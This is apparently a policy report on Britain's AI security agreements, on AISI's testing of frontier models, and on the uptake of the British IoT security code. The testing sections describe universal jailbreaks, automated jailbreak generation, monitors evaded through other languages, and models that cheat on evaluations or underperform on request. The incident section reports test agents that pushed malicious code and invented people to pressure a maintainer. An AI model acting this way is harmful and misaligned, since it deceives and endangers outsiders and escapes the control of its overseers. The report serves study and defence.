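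The American memorandum contains the most specific promise. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Outsiders can check this, and the institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. The institutes also intended to develop a "shared approach" to evaluation, which is much harder to check.

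Norway's agreement is the clearest about its legal force. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disclaims any rights or obligations under international or domestic law and makes cooperation subject to each country's available resources. It commits the two governments only to explore six areas, including AI testing, defence and computing infrastructure, so either could meet its commitment without taking any further action.

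Britain and Canada went furthest on technical standards. They plan to develop "interoperable" standards so that countries can recognise appropriate security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This could lead to mutual recognition, but the two governments intend to write the standards together rather than have Canada adopt British ones.

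Germany, like the other 26 EU member states, has less freedom to copy a British standard because EU law already covers the most capable models. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the cooperation reflected his country's EU membership and the powers of the EU's AI Office.

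Australia signed its agreement with Britain while it was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the aims as sharing information, doing joint research and supporting the Network, the international group of institutes that Britain chairs. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement could also lead to staff exchanges.

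These countries get methods and knowledge from Britain. None of the published texts names a British code, although Britain had issued its code on the cyber security of AI more than a year before it made the four agreements of 2026. Better test methods cannot create rules where none exist, but they can help with enforcement, because a regulator that knows how to test a model can check a company's claims about it.

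Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, welcomed the American memorandum because businesses benefit when countries test new models consistently. She also wanted governments to cooperate on standards for AI systems below the frontier, which most businesses use. The later agreements still concentrate on advanced AI.

### How the institute model spread

More governments have copied AISI than any British text on AI. The model was never purely British, though, because Britain and the United States both announced an institute in November 2023. Japan opened its institute in February 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that May, hosted by Britain and South Korea, several governments endorsed a statement of intent supporting such institutes. Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, and France followed in January 2025.

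AISI's published findings probably helped interest other governments in working with Britain. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

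Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the country endorsed the Seoul statement. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plan draws on AISI and similar bodies. Like AISI, the German institute will have a scientific mandate and no regulatory powers. AISI has £66 million a year, and most German proposals suggested a similar budget, from €60 million to at least €75 million. AISI also pays more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues recommended setting up the German institute as a state-owned company, partly so that it could pay competitive salaries.

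British parliamentary committees regard AISI's lack of legal powers as a weakness, whereas German industry groups want Germany's institute to have none, arguing that developers will be more open with testers who cannot punish them. Both views are reasonable, because Germany can leave enforcement to the EU's AI Office. If a country outside the EU copied only the institute, it could find dangerous weaknesses but would have nobody with the power to make developers fix them.

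Keeping testers and enforcers apart is difficult. The German institute began as a small unit drawn from the national cyber security office and the Federal Network Agency, which both have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues warned that developers might withhold confidential information from such a unit, and suggested that it share only general findings with the two regulators.

Institutes also work together without Britain. France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development in July 2026, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

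### The Network and its first guidance

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It later dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated on how to measure what AI models can do.

Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on eight broad principles. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and consider how a model performs in different languages. Five questions remained open, including how much of a dangerous test to publish. The AI Security Institute wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that Britain, as the Network's coordinator for 2026, would lead work to turn these ideas into detailed guidance.

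American officials described the Network as largely their own achievement. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US standards agency NIST wrote that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American institute, had founded the Network. NIST added that the agreed principles reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

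The Network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators, who test models other organisations have built. It covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

In *Best Practice*, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advise testers to start by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as how much a chatbot knows about breaking into computer networks. Testers should then check whether existing public tests suit that purpose. A test that every leading model passes cannot show which is best, and a model that saw the questions in training may score too high.

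Next, the institute adjusts instructions and settings over many attempts to get the model to perform at the level it wants to measure. Evaluators call this capability elicitation. To stop these adjustments from distorting the result, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, the institute might use 4, 150 and 46. Its staff should not look at the last 46 until they have finished tuning, because instructions fitted to those questions would make the model seem more capable than it is.

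This precaution makes the final result less precise. If the model gets half of the 46 questions right, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points for all 200. A new institute therefore needs many questions to tell two similar models apart. The Network similarly says that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the percentage.

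The institute should start with small trial runs, then put each question to the model several times. It should keep full records, including whether the model's safeguards were on. If another AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of the marks. Staff should also read transcripts, since a model may cheat by finding the answers online, refuse questions it could have answered, or behave differently because it recognises it is being tested.

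A small team could follow most of this advice, but it covers only part of what matters for misuse. The Network left out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a harmful task, and how to interpret results. An institute that followed the document could learn that a chatbot has the information needed to attack a hospital's network, but not how easily a criminal could get it to help. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next work on further guidance, especially for agents.

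The document also draws on American work, and its main foundation is NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated evaluations that was still a draft in February 2026. The Network refers evaluators to it at least ten times and takes three principles of test design from it: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs. Britain's main contributions are the advice on dividing up the questions and Inspect, AISI's testing software, which the Network recommends alongside Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore.

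Other members have added guidance. Canada's institute covered what evaluators should publish and what they should keep secret, and France's covered what to test first when money and time are short.

A country that follows the Network's advice is therefore adopting a joint product centred on American guidance. This doesn't affect whether the methods work, but it weakens the case for counting them as a benefit of adopting British standards, because any government can download the document without an agreement with Britain.

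### From a pledge in Seoul to law in California

Britain also helped to spread a standard among companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish policies explaining how they would assess severe risks from their models and what they would do if those risks became too high.

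By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. That is 60% of the signatories. None of the 12 is Chinese, although Chinese developers had signed.

All 12 policies include measures to stop people misusing a model's dangerous capabilities, 11 cover protecting the model from theft, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would require stronger protection. These thresholds were central to the earliest policies, but only 45% of signatories had published a policy that included them.

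Most of the policies concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR's list of the threats each policy covers does not include fraud. Only Cohere, a Canadian company, lists child sexual exploitation in its policy. Even if every signatory published and followed a policy, this would probably do little for victims of voice-cloning scams.

Similar duties have since become law elsewhere. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the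 binding AI Act.

Britain deserves only part of the credit for this. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September, before the summit at Bletchley Park. Britain used that summit and the one in Seoul to turn a few companies' practice into something governments expected of all leading developers. This may have made legislation easier, because companies find it hard to call a duty unworkable after promising to do it voluntarily. But lawmakers in California and the EU could also have worked directly from the companies' policies, and the similarities METR found do not show which source they used.

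At best, Britain spread a promise that other governments made binding. A developer that abandons its safety framework can now face penalties in California, under SB 53, but not in Britain. A country that wants this duty in its own law would do better to start from SB 53 than from anything Britain has enacted.

### Access to unreleased models

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times described this as the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

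A likely reason emerged two weeks later. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. AISI could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1 after the launch, because Anthropic was offering it only to a group of American organisations.

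The White House reversed the request in October, after lobbying by Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a sign that the Trump administration was softening its stance on international AI safety work.

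The 2024 memorandum gave Britain little help. It covers what the two institutes share, within national laws and contracts, and gives neither a right to receive models from developers. The White House could interrupt British testing with a request, without breaking the agreement or passing a law.

The interruption lasted only about a month, and Britain ended it through diplomacy, so close relations with Washington have some value. A smaller country would probably find it harder to get such a decision reversed. Countries that rely on AISI's findings are also exposed to such interruptions, because AISI cannot pass on results for a model it has not tested. Pralle and colleagues noted that until Germany has fully built up its own capacity, it depends substantially on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

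AISI's American partner has also changed, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If other governments come to trust American test results less, they will have more reason to want British ones as a second opinion. But AISI can provide one before a model's release only if the White House lets developers share the model with it.

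### Promises and practice

A signed text is poor evidence that anyone has done the work, as the two Canadian agreements show. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from 2024, the two governments agreed to put measures in place for staff exchanges and secondments and to share computing resources. AISI was to give its Canadian counterpart some of its priority access to a British research facility for joint work. When the governments renewed the partnership in October 2026, they were "exploring" staff exchanges, and their announcement did not mention shared computing. That wording could mean that the first exchanges had gone well and the governments wanted more, or that none had taken place.

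None of the five published texts sets a target for reducing misuse, names a date for reviewing progress, or requires either government to report publicly on what it has done. Britain and a partner could therefore do everything they agreed to without learning whether this had reduced fraud or cyberattacks.

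## Tests of AI models: what British evaluation protects, and for whom

AISI's model tests have the best evidence, of everything Britain offers, of changing what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described weaknesses that government testers found and changes the companies made in response. Most of those changes probably protect customers in every country where the companies sell, so they are a good reason to want Britain to test models but a weaker reason for other countries to adopt British standards.

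### From a test to a repair

UK AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Its staff work out how a particular kind of misuse might happen, such as an attack on an electricity network, and write tests for the skills an attacker would need. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, explains that staff design the tests and draft the report's outline before they receive a model, because the model may launch soon afterwards.

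At that time AISI was piloting three levels of testing. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If they showed something worrying, specialists spent another week or two looking for ways round the safeguards and trying to get the model to perform at its best. A large jump in ability called for several more weeks of expert work, which could include a trial comparing people who used the model with people who had only existing tools, such as a search engine. Testing a model at all three levels would probably take more than a month.

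Testers learn much more if the developer gives them more access than an ordinary customer has. UK AISI wants a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and a way to train the model further. An ordinary customer account would let testers check whether the safeguards work, but not how much damage someone could do after getting past them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, acknowledges that AISI often cannot train models further and so may underestimate what they can do.

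OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of how testing leads to repairs. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. According to OpenAI, AISI's testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts.

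AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its monitors. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system. Its testers also set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack worked.

A 2026 commentary for CEPA exaggerated this episode. It claimed that the weaknesses would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI made neither claim. It did not say that every report led to a fix or when it made each one, and a user who got past a safeguard would still be far from able to make a weapon.

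Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, early versions of its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. The testers found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic released the models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) says that one attack led the company to redesign its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar attacks possible. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote that biosecurity testing with the two companies had revealed dozens of weaknesses.

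This is fairly good evidence that testing changes company conduct, although most of it comes from companies that chose to cooperate and to publicise the results. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the access these companies gave and refers readers to their accounts for the details. The American institute also deserves part of the credit, because it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

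A White House request in September briefly ended AISI's early access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI and Anthropic launched that week. A late test of a model like these is still useful because its developer can fix it after launch, which isn't possible with downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

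### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier models. It had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests, in every model whose safeguards it tested.

Some of these attacks had become much harder to find. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a method that was already public. With the second model they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. But two models are too few to show a trend, and developers defend few other areas as heavily as biological misuse.

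Protection against other kinds of misuse was often much weaker, and some models answered harmful requests without any attack. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort developers had put into their safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably safer, and general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

A country worried about scams should therefore take little comfort from the biological results. AISI has started to work on more ordinary crime. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a method, published in 2026, for measuring how much chatbots can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software. But the weaknesses OpenAI described repairing with AISI's help all concerned biology.

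Attackers' methods are improving too. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals can also automate the search for jailbreaks, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will be less of an obstacle than it sounds.

### Who benefits from a repair

When OpenAI retrains a monitor after a test in London, the new monitor probably protects people in other countries too, since the company has little reason to keep a weaker one for some customers. OpenAI did not discuss particular countries, but it described the products as some of the most widely used AI systems in the world. Adopting British standards abroad can therefore reduce only the misuse that these fixes don't already prevent.

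The clearest opportunity for other countries is to test models from local developers. AISI picks models near the frontier, and it admitted in 2024 that this could miss others that pose risks. It is unlikely to test a smaller model that a Brazilian company trains for Portuguese speakers. If Brazil's own institute tested that model with AISI's free software before release, it might well find weaknesses that nobody else was looking for.

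Local deployment can also create weaknesses in a product built on a sound model. Some of the faults AISI found in OpenAI's product were in its configuration, which could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. A bank that connects the same model to its own website, customer files and payment system could make similar mistakes, and a test of OpenAI's product in London would not reveal them. The bank's regulator could require a test of the finished service, using British methods, before customers use it.

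Language may matter even more. AISI warned that an attacker can sometimes use a language that a model understands but the weaker AI system monitoring it does not. A safeguard that works well in English might therefore protect people less in countries where attackers and victims use another language.

### Joint tests in other languages

Members of the Network had looked into this in joint testing exercises. They ran three between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to improve their methods.

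| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Several | General academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and multilingual ability | Small differences in method can change the result |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | Harmful requests about privacy, violent and non-violent crime and intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards | Safeguards and automated marking both vary with the language |
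| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models acting as agents, which plan and use tools | Nine for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks | Testers need to check how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself |

Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* reports that ten countries took part. Singapore's institute ran the July tests on fraud and data leaks, and Britain's ran those on cyberattacks. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), officials stressed that the participants were not trying to rank models. The exercises are therefore of little use for judging which chatbot is safest, but they help a government that wants to know whether British tests would work in its own country.

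The February exercise, led by Singapore's institute, is the most relevant. Participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and both people and an AI model judged the answers. The safeguards varied in strength across languages and kinds of harm, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human ones. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local culture and that human judges need clearer instructions.

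A new institute can therefore reuse only part of a test designed in English: the software, the categories of harm and the general design. It cannot assume that a model which refuses a request in English will also refuse it in Telugu. A literal translation may also miss what makes a request dangerous. For example, a convincing scam in Malay has to sound like a message from a Malaysian bank, and a British tester would probably not know how such a message is worded.

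A less obvious problem is that marking may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Suppose, hypothetically, an AI judge misreads 2% of answers in English and 15% in Swahili. The Swahili score could then look better or worse than the English one even if the model behaved identically in both languages. A Kenyan institute would need Swahili speakers to check a sample of the marks before it drew any conclusion about Kenyan users.

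Local staff are essential, and Britain cannot easily supply them. In a country with several widely spoken languages, their work could cost more than setting up the British software. It also adds the most to what AISI already does, and a developer that receives the results can improve its safeguards for speakers of the languages tested everywhere.

### Open-weight models are catching up

Repairs to closed models lose some of their value once people can download an equally capable model without the same safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

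AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated computer networks. In one that had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gave these longer tests less weight because it had fewer of them and the simulated networks had no defenders.

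The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious use, ban accounts, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses those options permanently when it publishes the weights. Some developers try to remove dangerous material from the training data instead, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

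The lag between closed and open-weight models may change. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, but AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model then due for open-weight release, was well below the newest leading models in July.

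If the estimate is roughly right, a repaired safeguard on a leading closed model gives other countries about half a year before hackers can get similar help elsewhere. Signing an agreement with Britain would not lengthen this period. A government can use the time to update public computer systems, warn hospitals and banks, and train investigators. Early access to AISI's findings could help it decide what to do first.

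Open-weight models give new institutes one advantage, because anyone can download and test them without permission from a developer or the White House. A country that adopted British methods could check which of these models are most helpful to fraudsters in its own languages and tell its banks what to expect. But the benefit would have to come from better defences rather than repairs to the models.

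### What a test result leaves out

AISI's tests measure what models can do, but countries adopt standards hoping to have fewer victims. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explained that a test can prove a model has at least a certain level of ability. If the model fails, a user with more skill or better tools might still get it to succeed. It is also unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

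Tests of safeguards, by contrast, can overestimate the time needed to break them. Once AISI's experts have broken a safeguard in seven hours, that is known to be enough time for people with their skills and access, but somebody else might find a quicker way. A broken safeguard does not always put anyone in danger, because the model's answer to a harmful request may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

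Trials with people come closer to measuring misuse. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model than if they had only the internet. The help that safeguards are meant to block is therefore real. But someone with a workable plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a trial cannot measure how many people would try.

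Models can also distort their own scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer without solving the problem may look more dangerous than it is. Models can deliberately do worse when told to, although AISI found no sign of them planning this unprompted in more than 2,700 records of earlier tests.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of working with AISI support the claim that testing strengthens safeguards. Neither company gave figures on attempted misuse before and after a repair, and the effect of testing on the number of victims remains unknown.

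### When a test went wrong

AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk in July 2026. Its staff were comparing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth, and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

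In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The agents had acted this way between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete a hard task, and mistakes in the instructions led some of them to conclude wrongly that they could not solve it within the rules. AISI also conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

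AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to limit internet access, monitor tests as they run, and rethink how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

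The problem is unlikely to disappear with newer models. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

A country that copies AISI's most demanding tests takes on the same risk, perhaps without a national cyber security agency that can help as much as Britain's did. A new institute could reasonably leave those tests to AISI and begin by testing chatbots' safeguards in its country's languages, which does not require giving a model internet access.

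## Surveys of manufacturers: security codes that began in Britain

British AI standards are too recent to have a long record abroad, but Britain has exported a technology code before. In 2018 it published a security code for household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, speakers and thermostats. Yearly surveys since then show that the share of manufacturers following one of the code's main guidelines has risen from 10% to 41%. A British law that took effect in 2024 probably contributed. It is much less clear whether hackers now break into fewer devices.

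### From a British code to a European standard

The first three of the code's 13 guidelines were the most urgent. Devices should not share a default password, manufacturers should publish a way to report security flaws, and they should keep the software updated. Default passwords had already proved dangerous in 2016, when malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory passwords. Attackers used these devices to knock major websites offline.

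British officials took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies, governments and research bodies from around the world. ETSI published a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard kept the code's 13 headings and divided them into provisions that a laboratory could check. Other governments could then use an international text instead of a British policy paper, and ETSI lets anyone download its standards for free.

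Finland, Singapore and Germany used the standard for labels that help shoppers identify reasonably secure devices. India published a code with the same structure in 2021.

Binding rules came later than the voluntary guidelines and covered less. Since 29 April 2024, British law has banned universal default passwords and required manufacturers to publish a way to report flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Manufacturers can choose how long to provide updates, and most of the other guidelines remain voluntary. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia's new rules, which apply to devices made from 4 March 2026, match the British duty on reporting flaws. Australia took more than five years to move from its 2020 guidance to law.

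### How mutual recognition works

Since 2021, Finland and Singapore have accepted each other's security labels, so a company that wants to label a smart lamp in both countries pays for one assessment instead of two. Singapore made a similar agreement with Germany in 2022.

The countries first had to decide which labels were equivalent. Singapore's scheme has four levels. At the first, a device meets basic requirements such as unique passwords. At the second, the manufacturer also declares that it designed the product securely. At the third, a laboratory examines the software, and at the fourth, testers try to break into the device. Singapore treats a Finnish label as equal to its third level and a German one as equal to its second. The difference probably reflects who checks the device, since Finland uses approved outside inspectors and Germany relies largely on the manufacturer's own declaration.

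These agreements are possible because all three schemes use EN 303 645. They save manufacturers money, but the lamp is no safer than it was after its first assessment. Singapore also has to trust Finnish inspectors to do their work properly.

Mutual recognition for AI would also need a shared standard, an agreed way to check systems against it, and bodies that both countries trust to do the checking. ETSI has published the first two for the cyber security of AI.

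### What the survey counts

Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has run the manufacturer survey since 2018 for the IoT (internet of things) Security Foundation, an industry body. Its founder, David Rogers, helped write the British code, so he has an interest in its success. But the company publishes all its data, and anyone can check the entries against manufacturers' websites.

Each year the researchers look up the best-selling connected devices at popular retailers around the world, add any new manufacturers to their list, and remove those that have closed or stopped selling such devices. They then search each manufacturer's website for a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, even though shoppers cannot see whether its devices' software is secure. Panesar and colleagues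 call a missing policy an "insecurity canary", an early warning that the company may neglect security in other ways.

The share of manufacturers with a way to report flaws has risen in every year but one:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The fall in 2023 came from a change in the sample. Copper Horse expanded its list from 332 manufacturers to 446 that year, and many of the additions were probably lesser-known brands.

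Since 2020 the researchers have also applied a stricter test based on Britain's planned law. To pass, a manufacturer must have a policy and give some idea of when it will acknowledge and resolve a report. In 2025, 136 of 491 manufacturers (27.7%) passed.

### Before and after the British law

The table compares the last survey before the law took effect with the next two. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) provides the 2023 and 2024 figures, and those for 2025 come from Panesar and colleagues. The last three rows come from a smaller check of popular brands at major retailers.

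| Share of manufacturers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a policy, all regions | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |
| Passing the stricter test, all regions | 9.4% | 21.2% | 27.7% |
| With a policy, based in Europe | 18.8% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| With a policy, based in North America | 29.1% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| With a policy, based in Asia | 24.8% | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| With a policy, sold by British retailers | 56.1% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
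| With a policy, sold by EU retailers | 56.7% | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| With a policy, sold by US retailers | 37.9% | 45.3% | 77.8% |

The jump in 2024 was mostly real. Copper Horse added only 34 manufacturers that year, and the number with a policy rose from 107 to 163. Even if all 34 newcomers had one, at least 22 companies already on the list must have gained one since the previous survey. (A few may have had one all along. Copper Horse later found that it had overlooked Dyson's in 2023.)

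Over a longer period, the law's effect is harder to see. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, when the British code was voluntary, and by 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. This comparison slightly understates growth under the law, because the larger sample lowered the share in 2023. But Panesar and colleagues had expected faster progress by 2025. They estimated that, at the current rate, every manufacturer would have a policy by about 2040.

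The stricter test provides better evidence that the law mattered. British law requires manufacturers to say when they will respond to a report of a flaw, which they had less reason to do before. Among manufacturers with a policy, the share giving this information rose from 39% in 2023 to 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. Neve and Rogers also found that more than a dozen companies, including TP-Link, Logitech and Casio, mentioned the law on their websites. In 2023, Casio had offered no way to report flaws.

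Manufacturers based in Europe improved most in 2024, as one would expect from the British law if many of them sell in Britain. But the EU was also preparing its own law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted that October. Separate EU security rules for wireless devices took effect in August 2025. A French company that published a policy in 2024 may have been responding to British law, EU law or both. The survey has no control group of similar manufacturers that neither law affected, so it cannot separate the effects of the two laws.

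The check on retailers comes closest to a comparison between countries with and without the law. In 2024 the share of brands with a policy rose by 17 percentage points at British retailers, 5 at EU ones and 7 at American ones. But Copper Horse added three British retailers to the check that year. At the three British retailers it checked in both years, the share rose by 13 points, and about four fewer brands with a policy would have eliminated Britain's lead over the EU.

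American retailers then improved by 32 points in 2025, although the United States had no comparable national law. Part of this increase probably came from a change in method. Copper Horse checked 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the 15 most popular in 2025, and popular brands are more likely to have a policy. British influence may also explain some of the increase, since a brand that publishes a policy for British customers has little reason to hide it from Americans.

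Hoover responded to the law by restricting a product rather than improving it, telling British customers that it would block new users from one of its appliance apps from the day the rules took effect. Manufacturers new to the list were also less likely to have a policy. Of the 68 that joined in 2025, 16 had one (24%), compared with 183 of the 423 that stayed on the list (43%). Panesar and colleagues also found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name, which would make it hard for a regulator to find the maker and fine it.

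Small and anonymous sellers account for most of the remaining problem, and a country that copied the law would need some power over online marketplaces to reach them. Australia may show how much a second national law can add, but its rules took effect only after the 2025 survey.

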